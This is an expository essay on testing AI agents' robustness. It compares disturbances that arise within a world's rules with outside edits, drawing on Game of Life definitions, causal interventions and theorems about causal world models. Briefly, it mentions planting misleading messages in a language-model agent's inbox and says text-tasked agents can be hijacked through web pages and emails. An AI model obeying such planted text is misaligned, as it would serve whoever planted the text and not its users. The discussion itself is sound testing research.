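# Testing an AI agent's robustness from inside and outside its world

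## Two ways to disturb an agent

An AI agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions to reach a goal. Examples include the software that drives a car and a language model that books flights through a web browser. An agent is robust to the extent that it still reaches its goal when something disturbs it, and testers usually measure robustness by causing the disturbance themselves. Researchers call these disturbances perturbations, whether they affect the agent or its surroundings.

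When another vehicle cuts in front of a self-driving car on a motorway, the car's software has to brake or change lanes. In a laboratory, a tester can instead overwrite pixels in the software's camera image so that the lane ahead looks empty when it is not. Either perturbation may end in a crash. The other vehicle was in the next lane a second earlier, in view of the cameras, and had to drive across the space between, whereas nothing that happened on the road produced the altered pixels.

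An embedded perturbation is a disturbance that reaches the agent through the world's own rules. An external perturbation, or outside edit, is a change that someone makes from outside those rules. The distinction comes from Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar's *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021), a blog post about a toy world where the difference is much easier to see than on a road. The type of perturbation depends on the route it takes, regardless of anyone's intent. A tester can stage the cut-in with a hired driver on a closed track, or by placing a second car in a simulator before the run starts. The perturbation is still embedded as long as the second car then moves the way cars move.

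### The standard model of an agent in a world

Most technical work on agents uses a model called the Markov decision process, or MDP. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* presents the model for reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The agent is the part that learns and decides, and the environment is everything outside it. At each time step, the environment is in some state and the agent picks an action. One step later, the agent receives a reward and the environment is in a new state.

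The dynamics are the rules that turn one state into the next. In an MDP they are a function p(s′, r | s, a), which gives the probability that the next state is s′ and the reward is r when the agent takes action a in state s. For any given s and a, these probabilities add up to one. They depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that matters for the future. A state for the motorway would therefore need the speeds of the cars as well as their positions.

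In the simplest version of the model, the agent sees the state itself. A car's software instead gets camera images and radar returns, from which it has to infer where the other cars are. What the agent receives is its observation, and the rule it uses to choose actions based on its observations is its policy.

One of the chapter's examples is small enough to show both kinds of perturbation. A robot collects empty cans in an office, and its state is only its battery charge, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the charge is low, go back to recharge. A search that begins on high charge leaves the charge high with probability α and reduces it to low with probability 1 − α. A search that begins on low charge runs the battery flat with probability 1 − β. Someone then has to rescue the robot, which receives a reward of −3, compared with +1 for each can it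 collects. Waiting uses no charge, so a drop from high to low while the robot waits has probability zero under the dynamics.

A tester who wants to see how this robot handles a low battery can let it search until the charge falls, which the dynamics already allow. The tester can also set the charge to low from outside while the robot waits. The dynamics don't allow that change, but the robot can reach the same state by searching, so if its policy depends only on the state, it will act as if searching had used up the charge. In a world with two states, the outside edit is therefore unrealistic only at the moment it happens. In a larger world, an edit can also leave the agent in a state that the dynamics could never have produced.

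Embedded and external perturbations can both strike the environment, given where the textbook draws the boundary between agent and environment. Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment, and that usually includes a robot's own motors and sensors. The car's camera and brakes are therefore part of the environment. Mud from a lorry's wheels, which is an embedded perturbation, can ruin the camera image, and so can a tester who overwrites the pixels, which is an external one. The boundary is also a matter of choice. One exercise in the chapter asks whether a driver's actions begin at the pedals and steering wheel, at the torque on the tyres, at the muscles, or at the choice of where to go. In practice, according to Sutton and Barto, the boundary is settled once someone has chosen the states, actions and rewards of a particular task.

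The effect of a disturbance also depends on whether it comes before or after the agent acquires its policy. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a mouse on three squares of partly icy floor. The mouse starts in the middle and ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse can learn this over repeated trials, its policy changes. If the experimenter changes something in a single trial after the mouse has finished learning, its policy stays the same, even if it no longer makes sense. The paper calls the first a pre-policy intervention and the second a post-policy intervention. A robustness test on a finished system is normally post-policy. A self-driving car that brakes for a vehicle cutting in is applying a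 policy that already covers the case, not adapting as the mouse does over repeated trials.

Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. By this definition, a trained policy with its learning switched off is generally not an agent, but the training process that produced it is. Most of the literature on robustness uses "agent" more loosely, to mean whatever is choosing the actions, and that is enough for describing a test.

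### Conway's Game of Life

The British mathematician John Horton Conway devised the Game of Life in 1970. It is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update together by one fixed rule. Each cell is live or dead and has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. A live cell stays alive if it has two or three live neighbours, and otherwise dies. A dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three live neighbours, and otherwise stays dead. Wikipedia's *Conway's Game of Life* describes the result as a zero-player game, because a person chooses the starting board and the rest follows with no further input. In MDP terms, Life has dynamics but no actions, rewards or chance.

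Four live cells in a two-by-two square form a *block*. Each has three live neighbours, so all four survive, and no dead cell nearby has more than two, so the block does not change unless something disturbs it. If a tester deletes one of its cells, the gap has three live neighbours and the cell returns at the next step. If the tester adds a live cell edge to edge with the block, two of the block's cells then have four live neighbours and die, and after four steps the board is empty.

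A *glider* is a pattern of five live cells that returns to its original shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. It keeps travelling across the board as long as nothing is in its way. An *eater* is a small stationary pattern that can absorb a glider. When a glider arrives along a suitable diagonal, the two patterns interact for a few steps, the glider disappears, and the eater returns to its original form.

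The Game of Life is Turing complete, which means that a large enough starting pattern can carry out any computation that a computer can. In principle, an agent could therefore exist in Life as a very large arrangement of live cells, made of the same material as everything around it.

### Flint's definition of an optimizing system

In a 2020 essay, *The Ground of Optimization*, Alex Flint proposed a way to recognise goal-directed behaviour without first picking out an agent. In Krakovna and Kumar's summary, an optimizing system reaches one of a few target configurations from a wide range of starting points, which together form its basin of attraction, and it does so even if something perturbs it. A ball in a valley qualifies because it comes to rest at the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, even if something pushes it on the way. Krakovna and Kumar matched this and three of Flint's other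 examples to patterns in Life.

| Physical example | Counterpart in Life | What a disturbance does | Optimizing system? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bottle cap | Block | Easily knocks it out of its state | No |
| Satellite in orbit | Glider | Sends it on a new course, with no return to the old one | No |
| Ball in a valley | Eater | It ends in the same state from a variety of starts | Yes |
| Ball in a valley with a robot to help it | "Mobile eater" that seeks out other patterns (hypothetical) | The same, from a wider variety of starts | Yes |

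The verdict depends on which disturbances the tester considers. A block regrows a missing cell, so a tester who only deleted single cells would find it robust. Krakovna and Kumar at first counted the empty board as an optimizing system, because a few stray live cells on it die out and leave it empty again. They then noticed that any finite pattern "recovers" in the same way from stray cells in the empty areas around it, so their criterion would count every such pattern as an optimizing system, and they corrected the post. *Defining optimization*, an undated wiki page on agent foundations (the theoretical study of what agents are), reports that no formal definition of an optimizing system has won acceptance. It accepts that a simple system that only settles into a resting state is an optimizer, though a boring one. A bottle cap remains a difficult case, because putting it on a bottle of water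 drastically narrows where the water can go, yet few people would call the cap an optimizer.

For robustness testing, the definition's more important gap is that it requires recovery from perturbations without specifying where they come from. Krakovna and Kumar take two measures of robustness from Flint's essay, the size of the disturbances and the number of dimensions along which they can occur. Neither depends on how a disturbance arrives. Kenton and colleagues point out that the definition also leaves open which part of an optimizing system is the agent and which part is its environment. Without that division, there is no way to classify a disturbance as something the environment did to the agent.

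This distinction hardly matters for the ball in the valley. We can treat the person who nudges the ball as outside the system, and the ball rolls back. We can also treat the nudge as an event within a larger system that started with a ball, a valley and a person about to push. In the Game of Life, we have to choose between the two descriptions because the starting board determines everything that follows. Anything that disturbs a pattern at step 100 either developed from something on the board at step 0 or broke the rules.

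### Embedded and external perturbations

Krakovna and Kumar made this choice because they were concerned about advanced AI. They observe that most practical work on AI builds and enforces a boundary between agent and environment, which reinforcement learning does by specifying how the two interact. They expect that nobody will be able to enforce such a boundary around highly capable agents in general domains. Agents might also emerge in systems where no one designed how they connect to the rest of the world. Krakovna and Kumar therefore wanted definitions that work when an agent and its surroundings are made of the same stuff.

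In their set-up, the agent is a finite pattern, and its context, the starting surroundings in which someone places it, is also a pattern. The board then runs from there. A pattern counts as robust if it reaches its target in every context from a chosen set, so all the variation that tests it is present at the start. They concede that this departs from the intuitive idea of a perturbation, which is an intervention on the board at some later step. They suggest that a definition based on these external perturbations could also be illuminating. The advantage they see in their own approach is that many mid-run disturbances need no intervention, because the starting board can contain something that will cause them.

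Their example is a glider set to hit the pattern after k steps. A glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so the tester sets k by choosing how far away to place it. A glider that starts about 25 cells away arrives after roughly 100 steps. To disturb the pattern from outside, the tester instead runs the board to step k, stops it, flips one cell by hand and lets it continue.

These tests differ even when the two disturbances hit at the same moment. The glider is on the board from the beginning and occupies cells all along its path, so other objects can block it, and a sufficiently complex pattern could detect it and prepare. It brings five live cells and has to meet the pattern's outer edge first. The cell flip cannot be detected in advance, changes exactly one cell, and may happen deep inside the pattern, where no glider could get without first passing through the rest. Success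 on one test is therefore weak evidence about the other. Absorbing every glider on its lane does not show that an eater can survive the loss of one of its own cells, and a block's ability to regrow a missing cell is little help against a glider, which brings additional live cells.

One reader of the post doubted that the difference was fundamental. The reader argued that an experimenter is also part of some world, so one can always expand the description to include the experimenter, which makes the intervention embedded. The reader still preferred to keep perturbations inside the game to avoid this complication. One author replied that some external perturbations probably have no embedded equivalent. This is correct for Life as it stands, since some patterns have no possible predecessor and only an outside edit can put them on the board midway. The reader's argument applies better to real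 machines. Someone who hacks a car's camera feed breaks no law of physics, and the attack is external only relative to a model of the world that includes roads and traffic but not computer networks. Whether a perturbation is embedded or external therefore depends on which world, with which rules, the test is about.

The choice between disturbing an agent from inside its world and from outside it affects what a tester can learn. An insurer who wants to know how often a self-driving car will hit vehicles that cut in needs disturbances that traffic can produce, in roughly the proportions found on real roads. An engineer who suspects that the software ignores the left half of its camera image may find out sooner by blanking that half, although nothing on a road would blank it so cleanly. With a language-model agent, a tester can plant a misleading message in the inbox the agent reads, or can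 alter the model's internal state directly. Whether or not the agent then fails, the tester has to work out which claims about the system each kind of test supports.

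## The two definitions compared

### Robustness within a set of contexts

Krakovna and Kumar define robustness in terms of patterns. A *pattern* is a complete state of the infinite Life board, represented as a function that assigns true (live) or false (dead) to each pair of whole-number coordinates (i, j). A pattern is finite if only finitely many cells are live. The agent p is a finite pattern, and its context c is also a pattern.

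To place p in c, a tester has to decide which cells of c to overwrite. A third pattern, the *mask* m, marks them, and an operation called *instantiation* combines the three:

> cₘ(p)(i, j) = p(i, j) if m(i, j) is true, and c(i, j) otherwise.

Unless the tester chooses otherwise, the mask covers the agent's live cells and every cell that touches one of them. Placing a block therefore clears a four-by-four square and puts the block in the middle. If a glider in the context overlaps the square, this erases only the part of the glider inside it.

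The resulting board, c(p) for short, then runs by the ordinary rule. A *property* P is a set of boards. A run *achieves* P if the board belongs to P at some step, and *fixes* P if the board belongs to P at every step from some point on. Krakovna and Kumar's definition is then:

> p is robust for P within C if and only if, for every context c in C, the run that starts from c(p) achieves P.

For an eater, C can be the boards with one glider approaching along a suitable diagonal, and P the single board that holds only the eater. The largest set C for which the statement holds is the *basin of attraction* of p and P. These sets are easy to get wrong. The post at first described the eater as absorbing any spaceship (a pattern that travels across the board, as a glider does) heading its way, but the claim was narrowed after a reader pointed out that this works only for gliders on a particular diagonal.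 The basin is also larger than the set of single-glider boards, because many other patterns die out on their own before touching the eater.

"Achieves" is a weak requirement for a test of disturbances. Suppose P is the set of boards with a block at a certain spot, and a glider is due to hit that block at step 100. The run achieves P at step 0, even if the glider later destroys the block. Krakovna and Kumar note that they could have required the run to fix P instead, and that the two versions agree when P is stable (a board in P never leaves it). "Fixes" is the more sensible requirement when a disturbance arrives late, so the comparison below uses it.

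### The same definition with outside edits

Krakovna and Kumar mention an alternative definition based on external perturbations but do not write it out. It needs one addition. Let an *edit* be a step number k together with a rule e that turns one board into another, for example by flipping a particular cell. The tester runs the board for k steps, applies e and lets the run continue. If "step" stands for one update of the board and E for the set of edits under test, then:

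> p is robust for P within C under the edits E if and only if, for every c in C and every edit (k, e) in E, the run that starts from e(stepᵏ(c(p))) fixes P.

In Life, the next board depends only on the current one, so an edited run continues exactly as if it had started from the edited board. Suppose a tester draws a glider beside an eater that has sat undisturbed for 100 steps. The eater looks the same as it did at the start, so the edited board is just a starting board with the eater in a different context. If C already includes that context, the edit adds no new test.

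Edits allow tests that instantiation does not in two situations. First, the tester may change the agent itself, whereas instantiation always puts p on the board whole. Second, the agent may have changed during the run. For example, a Life pattern that works as a computer could count the gliders it detects and keep the total in its memory. If it has detected an approaching glider and the tester then deletes that glider, the agent has a record of a glider that is no longer on the board. Starting p afresh in the emptied surroundings would not reproduce this, because p would start with an empty memory. The equivalent for a self-driving car is a lorry that disappears from the road between two camera frames.

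The external definition also needs more information about the agent. According to an author's reply to a reader, the mask applies only at the moment of instantiation. After that, the board is an ordinary state, and nobody needs to know which cells belong to the agent. A tester who wants to edit only the agent's surroundings at step 100 does need to know, but the post does not supply an operation for finding the agent again. The agent's boundary is obvious if it is an eater, but someone has to choose one if it is a pattern that moves, grows or merges with things it meets.

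Instantiation is itself an outside act, since someone clears a space on the board and inserts the agent before the world starts running. Krakovna and Kumar's definition thus allows unlimited interference at step 0 and none afterwards. The resulting board may have no possible predecessor. This doesn't affect the mathematics, which concerns only later states, but it does affect what a test result means, because a context can obey the world's laws from step 0 onwards and still depict a situation that the world could never have reached. A tester who cares about this can restrict C to contexts where c(p) has predecessors going back enough steps.

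### Unlimited edits and limited ones

If E contains every possible edit, robustness under E implies robustness within every set of contexts. In any context c′, let the run continue for k steps, past whatever disturbance it contains. An unlimited tester can produce the resulting board by an edit. An agent that withstands all edits reaches its target from that board, so it also reaches it in c′.

No agent withstands all edits. The tester can blank the board, and an empty Life board stays empty. The tester can also replace the agent with a block, or with an unrelated pattern of a million cells. Since the edited board can be anything, the condition requires every possible run to end up in P. It no longer depends on p, so it holds for all agents or for none. A target that satisfies it has to include the empty board and every pattern that never changes, so it is hardly a target. Flint makes the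 same point about optimizing systems in general in *The ground of optimization*. Every basin of attraction has an outer rim, and a system pushed beyond it "dies", Flint's term for no longer returning.

The implication is therefore true, but it is useless until the tester sets a perturbation budget, a limit on how large or how frequent the disturbances may be. The embedded definition needs a limit just as much, and C provides it. Without that limit, a context could surround the agent with harmful debris right up to the edge of the mask.

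Once the testers have budgets, passing either test does not imply passing the other. Suppose the external tester may delete one live cell at any step, and the embedded tester may send one glider along the lane that suits an eater. The eater passes the embedded test but fails the external one. It is a bent chain of seven live cells, and deleting the middle one leaves two separate groups of three. Under Life's rule, those six cells turn in four steps into a *beehive*, a ring of six live cells that never changes. A block passes the external test because it regrows any one of its four cells, but a glider can destroy it.

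Each budget lets a tester produce boards that the other does not. Enlarging one budget does not help much unless it then includes everything the other allows. For example, a tester who may flip ten cells at once can draw a whole glider, but can also make many changes that no glider could.

Comparing two budgets requires a measure of size. Krakovna and Kumar list three options without choosing one: the number of live cells, the smallest rectangle that encloses them, and Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces the pattern. One deletion is a smaller disturbance than a glider by cell count, but the glider is smaller in terms of what happens on actual boards, because random Life patterns often throw off gliders as they settle down, whereas a lone cell never goes missing from the middle of a stable pattern. A reader of the post proposed a measure that takes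 this into account: the fewest cells one must switch on in an empty board for it to eventually evolve into the pattern. This measure assigns a small size to patterns that the world readily produces, though the reader conceded that it fails for infinite contexts.

Budgets can also apply to the rules, as in robust Markov decision processes, where an opponent chooses the dynamics from a limited set.

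### Enlarging the world

One can always expand the world until it includes the experimenter, as the sceptical reader of the post suggested. For example, a new world could consist of the Life board and a list of scheduled edits, each with a countdown. At every step, this world updates the board by Conway's rule, lowers each countdown by one and carries out any edit whose countdown has reached zero. A cell that an edit flips at step 100 now flips because of an entry present in the list at step 0, so the flip counts as embedded.

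The enlarged world is no longer Life, however, because its board breaks Conway's rule whenever an edit comes due. The agent still gets no warning of the flip, since the list has no effect on the board until the edit happens. Reclassifying the flip as embedded does not give it the features that made the glider a different test.

Life also allows a version of the construction that follows Conway's rule. Because Life patterns can carry out any computation, a large enough pattern can simulate a second, smaller Life board. Another part of the large board can act as an experimenter and flip a cell in the simulation. The flip is external to the small board's world, because it breaks the rules for an agent there, but embedded in the large board's world, where every step follows the rules.

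The author replied that some external perturbations probably have no embedded form. In a fixed world this is certain, and Life's speed limit is enough to show it, even without the boards that have no predecessor. A cell's next state depends only on itself and its eight neighbours, so an influence spreads by at most one cell per step. The default mask covers all the neighbours of every live cell in the agent, so nothing outside the mask can reach the agent's original cells by step 1, and they are in the same state in every context. A tester who deletes one of an eater's cells at step 1 therefore produces a board that no context could produce by then. In a large agent, the same holds for deeper cells until outside influence can reach them.

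Both are therefore right, given their different assumptions. The reader expands the world to include the disturbance, while the author keeps the world fixed. A robustness claim needs a fixed world, because the set C is undefined until someone specifies the states and rules. For example, if someone might hack a car's camera feed, the tester has to decide whether computer networks are part of the world under test. If they are, a test without any hacking leaves out something that can happen.

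### Robustness and retargetability

Flint's essay also included a measure called *retargetability*, which is how easily a small change gives a system a different goal. Krakovna and Kumar define it in terms of robustness. A pattern p is retargetable for a set of properties G if there is some context set C such that, for each property Pᵢ in G, a small change to p yields a pattern pᵢ that is robust for Pᵢ within C.

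One example is a *glider gun*, a pattern that keeps emitting gliders. Each of the four goals is to get a glider into a different quadrant of the board, and rotating the gun switches between them. C consists of boards where stationary objects are clear of the gun and its line of fire. Another example is a pattern that works as a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a tape. It computes some function of the input on its tape, so changing the input changes the target output.

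Krakovna and Kumar suggest that it may be difficult for a pattern to be both robust and retargetable. If a small change is enough to give the agent a new goal, the surroundings might make that change. For example, if a glider flips a symbol on the Turing machine's input tape, the machine still works perfectly, but towards the wrong output. They present this trade-off as a possibility and list its extent among their open questions.

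In the definition of retargetability, whoever sets up the board changes p to pᵢ from outside. Retargetability endangers robustness only if some context in C can bring about the same change from within. The Turing machine is vulnerable because its goal is stored in a few cells that a stray glider might hit. The glider gun is safer. Someone with a copy of the board can easily rotate the gun, but this moves every live cell in it. A passing glider would find it almost impossible to do that and is far more likely to wreck the gun.

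An agent can therefore be easy to redirect and hard to hijack if its owner can change its goal through a channel that the rest of its world can't use. A language-model agent that takes its task from text is closer to the Turing machine, because web pages and emails also reach it as text.

### Interventions and law-abiding alternatives

Theorists of causation have argued over a choice much like the one between edits and contexts. They study *counterfactuals*, statements about what would have happened if some event had gone differently. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) explains that in a deterministic world, a different event requires either a breach of the laws of nature or different background conditions. Most philosophers have followed David Lewis in choosing the breach, a "small miracle" just before the event that leaves the earlier past unchanged.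 The computer scientist Judea Pearl replaced the miracle with a precise operation on equations.

In Pearl's framework, a causal model has background variables, whose values come from outside the model, and internal variables, each with an equation that computes it from other variables. The operation do(Y = 3) replaces the equation for Y with Y = 3. Everything downstream of Y responds to the new value, and everything upstream does not change. This is an outside edit under the Life definitions because it cuts Y off from its usual causes and leaves the other equations in force.

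The alternative that keeps the laws intact is a *backtracking* counterfactual. All the equations stay in place, and the background variables change by as little as will make Y equal to 3. Changing a context in Life is the same kind of change, because the starting board corresponds to the background variables and Conway's rule corresponds to the equations. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) treats a change to a background variable as a supposition by someone who is unsure of its value, not as an intervention.

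A small model from von Kügelgen and colleagues shows how far the two definitions can diverge. It has three internal variables, X = U_X, Y = X + U_Y and Z = X + Y + U_Z, where each U is a background variable. If we observe X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, then U_X = 1, U_Y = 1 and U_Z = −1. What would Z have been if Y had been 3?

| How Y comes to be 3 | X | U_Y | Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside edit: replace the equation for Y | 1 | 1 (no longer used) | 3 |
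| Change only the background variable of Y | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Change only the background variable of X | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Change both, half each | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

Y has the same value in every row, and Z varies because X also affects Z directly. A disturbance caused by X comes with X's other effects. For example, heavy rain blurs a car's camera image and also makes the road slippery. Blurring the image in software tests how the car drives with a blurred image on a dry road, which may be useful to know but doesn't show how it drives in the rain.

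In the second row, the law-abiding change gives the same result as the edit, because U_Y affects only Y. An outside edit is a fair substitute for an embedded perturbation if the world contains a cause that changes the edited variable and nothing else. A smear of mud on the lens is close to being such a cause. Inside a Life pattern there is normally none, because each cell responds only to its neighbours, and a change in a neighbour also affects other cells.

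Backtracking has its own drawback, which is that the question of what would be different "had Y been 3" no longer has a single answer. Von Kügelgen and colleagues deal with this by preferring background conditions close to the actual ones, which requires a definition of "close". A tester who wants a disturbance to hit at step 100 must likewise choose among the many contexts that would cause one. Von Kügelgen and colleagues do not regard backtracking as a replacement for interventions, and they cite the philosopher James Woodward's view that the two suit different questions. Interventions are for testing whether one thing causes another, while backtracking helps with diagnosis, working out what must have been different earlier for the present to look as it does.

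Causal modellers also routinely enlarge the world. For each variable, they add an extra node with an arrow pointing to that variable. When the node is "off", the variable follows its usual equation, and when the node is set to a value, the variable takes that value. Intervening in the small model is then the same as observing a setting of the extra node in the large one. This works mathematically, but the extra node has no causes inside the model, so the enlarged model can't be used to predict when an edit will happen.

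### What robustness to interventions requires of an agent

Interventions also matter for robustness testing because they bear on what an agent has learned. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent able to do well under a large enough set of interventions must have learned a causal model of its environment. A causal model here is a diagram of which variables directly influence which, together with the probabilities that govern each influence. They measure performance by *regret*, which is how far an agent's expected score falls short of the best possible.

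For example, falling air pressure moves a barometer's needle to "low" and also makes rain more likely. An agent sees the needle and decides whether to carry an umbrella. As long as only the weather varies, the rule "carry it when the needle is low" works well, and the agent need not know whether low pressure or the needle causes the rain. If a tester holds the needle at "low" by hand, an agent that knows the causes ignores the reading, while one that follows the rule carries an umbrella on dry days. Changes in the weather, which are embedded, would not have exposed this difference unless barometers in this world sometimes broke.

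In the theorem, the agent knows which intervention has taken place. This makes its task easier, so an agent that had to identify the intervention itself would need at least the same knowledge. The proof then recovers the causal model from the agent's choices alone, which is surprising because a choice to take or leave an umbrella seems to reveal little.

Suppose carrying the umbrella earns 3 points in rain and loses 1 point on a dry day. The tester covers the barometer, forces the pressure down and wants to find r, the resulting chance of rain. Carrying the umbrella gains 3r − (1 − r) = 4r − 1 points on average, so the agent's choice shows only whether r is above one quarter. The tester therefore offers a lottery, forcing the pressure down with probability q and otherwise keeping the day dry. The average gain is now q(4r − 1) − (1 − q) = 4qr − 1. As q rises, an agent that always makes the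 best choice starts carrying the umbrella at q = 1/(4r). If it starts at q = 0.5, then r is 0.5. (When r is below one quarter, the tester mixes in forced rain instead.) Repeating this with the pressure forced up gives the chance of rain at high pressure, and if the two chances differ, pressure influences rain.

The full proof applies this method to every variable that affects the score. An online explainer, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, explains the intuition as an induction. To control the outcome despite disturbances, the agent must know how the outcome's direct causes affect it, then how their causes affect them, and so on.

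The set of interventions that the theorem needs is very large:

- It includes every *local intervention*, which replaces a variable's value by a fixed function of that value alone. Holding it constant, shifting it by a fixed amount and swapping true for false are all examples.
- It includes every random mixture of these, like the lottery above.
- It covers every variable in the environment, including those the agent cannot observe. Hiding some of the agent's inputs also counts.
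- It leaves out changes to the agent's decision and to its goal.

Richens and Everitt restrict the theorem to local interventions because a tester can carry them out without knowing the causal diagram. A rule such as "make Y depend on X" requires that knowledge, because it would create a loop if Y were a cause of X.

Some of these interventions are changes of context. A variable with no causes in the model, such as the air pressure here, can take a new value without breaking the world's rules. Most of the others are outside edits, because they replace the value that those rules produced. Holding the needle in place cuts it off from the air pressure, while shifting its reading by a fixed amount leaves it moving with the pressure but always off by that amount. An agent that copes with every change of context might still rely on the needle, so the theorem does not show that it has a full causal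 model.

The theorem has two further conditions. The best decision has to depend on how the environment behaves, since otherwise the agent has no need to learn anything. The agent's decision also must not affect the part of the environment that determines its score. Deciding whether to carry an umbrella meets this second condition, because it does not change the weather, but the can-collecting robot, the self-driving car and almost everything else that people call an agent do not. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to those cases, and *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proved that it does. The theorem still holds only for "almost all" environments. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as a variable that alters the spread of the outcomes but never their average.

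The proof still recovers an approximate model from an imperfect agent, as long as the agent's regret stays below some small bound. The model's errors grow in proportion to that bound, and it may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt ran the recovery method on simulated agents in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables, to measure how its errors depended on regret. They also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies under interventions.

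The theorem assumes that an agent succeeds under all mixtures of interventions on all variables. A test suite tries a finite number on a few, so passing one does not meet that condition. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to a smaller set still implies some causal knowledge, but the theorem does not establish how much. "Learned" here means only that the agent's policies across all the interventions contain the same information as the causal model, which someone could extract by the lottery method. The theorem does not show whether a neural network stores a recognisable diagram.

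A similar result applies to agents whose goals vary while their world stays the same. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent competent at a rich enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an approximate model of the dynamics, meaning how likely each next state is after each action. Together with Richens and Everitt's theorem, this implies that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new tasks. The dynamics give the probability of moving from one whole state to another, but they may not determine which variables within the state influence which others.

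Knowing the dynamics is enough for an agent to handle some outside edits. If a tester overwrites the entire state once and then lets the ordinary rules resume, an agent that sees the new state and knows the dynamics from there can carry on. It needs the finer causal knowledge when an edit holds one variable fixed while the others keep responding to each other, as with the needle.

In practice, nobody tells an agent which disturbance has occurred. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies agents that see only their own run, so they must infer from it what kind of world they are in and hold whatever they know about that world in memory. Such an agent can get evidence of a glider during the 100 steps it travels before hitting, but gets no evidence of an edit until it has happened.

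## Proofs and exhaustive counts in toy worlds

Conway's rule is deterministic and takes two sentences to state, so mathematicians can prove that certain things never happen on a Life board, and a program can try every arrangement of a small enough region. These methods give exact answers to several questions that the two definitions of robustness raise.

### Patterns with no predecessor

A *Garden of Eden* is an infinite board that no other board turns into, so it can only be the first board of a run. An *orphan* is a finite pattern that never appears on any board with a predecessor. Every Garden of Eden contains an orphan. Salo and Törmä (2019) distinguish the two terms this way in *Gardens of Eden in the Game of Life*.

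Life enthusiasts knew from the start that their game had Gardens of Eden, patterns that no earlier board can produce. According to LifeWiki's *Problem*, a list of solved and open questions about Life, this followed from a theorem that Edward Moore proved in 1962 for a wide class of cellular automata. Gardens of Eden exist because the rule loses information. If a five-by-five block is dead except for a live centre cell, that cell dies at the next step and brings nothing to life, so the next board is the same as if the block had been empty.

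A square of m × m such blocks has at most (2²⁵ − 1)^(m²) arrangements that can lead to different results, because one of each block's 2²⁵ arrangements is redundant. Each arrangement of the square determines the next state of every cell except those in the outermost ring. The remaining (5m − 2)² cells can form 2^((5m − 2)²) patterns. Once m passes roughly 465 million, there are more patterns than arrangements to produce them, so some patterns have no predecessor.

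This argument shows that orphans exist without producing one. In *Cultivating the Garden of Eden*, Beer (2022) credits Roger Banks with finding the first orphan in 1971, a pattern of 33 by 9 cells with 226 of them live. Beer, a cognitive scientist, also searched for the smallest orphan. Checking all 563 trillion patterns that fit in a seven-by-seven square took several years of computing, and none was an orphan. Beer's catalogue lists 35,550 orphans at ten by ten. The search had not settled whether any exist at eight by eight or nine by nine.

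A tester who pastes a random seven-by-seven patch onto a board midway through a run is therefore adding something that Life could have produced on its own, though perhaps not next to the cells already there. A large enough random patch almost certainly contains an orphan, so Life could not have produced it. People who watch only small boards would not expect this. *29-year-old Conway conjecture settled* (Goucher, 2022) reproduces an email in which Conway warned that "Experience is a bad guide to large configurations".

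Discarding every board that has no predecessor would take the tester a lot of computation. Salo and Törmä (2023), in *Structure and computability of preimages in the Game of Life*, built patterns whose possible predecessors each correspond to a solution of a logic circuit. Deciding whether a board with finitely many live cells has a predecessor is therefore NP-complete. A proposed solution to such a problem is quick to check, but no known method solves every case quickly. No algorithm can decide the question for all infinite boards that repeat periodically.

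A board that has a predecessor may still be impossible to reach late in a run. Salo and Törmä (2022), in *What can oracles teach us about the ultimate fate of life?*, proved that for every n, some board can be reached in n steps but not in n + 1. Their proof uses a stable background that repeats a six-by-three block of cells across the whole plane. Changing a finite number of its cells causes damage that spreads left and right by one column per step and never heals. To get a pattern with the required property, they change one cell, run the board for n steps and cut out a large piece from the middle. One of their examples can occur at step 28 of a run but at no later step. Whether an outside edit has an embedded counterpart can therefore depend on when the tester makes it.

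### A patch that nothing can build

In 1972, Conway asked whether some stable pattern has no predecessor except itself, ignoring debris that fades away at a distance. Salo and Törmä answered one version of this question in the same 2022 paper. They found a patch of 22 by 28 cells, with eight cells missing from each corner, that can be on the board only if it was in the same place one step earlier. By the same reasoning, it must have been there at every earlier step, back to step 0.

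They found the patch with a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions or shows that none exists. The smallest finite stable pattern containing the patch has 306 live cells. By April 2025, enthusiasts had used other patches of this kind to make a pattern with only 154, according to LifeWiki's *Unique father problem*. Colliding gliders cannot build these patterns, but they can build every stable pattern of up to 20 cells, as Goucher reports. Much remains unknown about patterns between those sizes. Twenty gliders can build one unit of the repeating design in the 2022 patch, but when Goucher wrote, nobody knew whether gliders could build two units side by side.

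Salo and Törmä prove that a glider can wreck the patch, and that a helper who can rewrite every cell outside the patch's area after each step still cannot restore it. A tester whose budget covers only the surroundings could therefore never rebuild the patch, which would require editing cells inside its area.

Even within a fixed world, Life's speed limit means that some outside edits have no embedded form. Some edits that draw orphans or self-forcing patches also have none, for different reasons. If a tester draws an orphan beside an agent at step 100, no starting board could have led to the result. If the tester draws a self-forcing patch there instead, a suitable starting board may exist, but only one that already had the patch in that place. An agent that stayed put would then have spent all 100 steps next to the patch. A moving agent might come across it, but the patch, unlike a glider,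 can never arrive somewhere it was absent. The edited board may therefore be reachable, even though the history the edit gives the agent, in which the patch first appears at step 100, is impossible.

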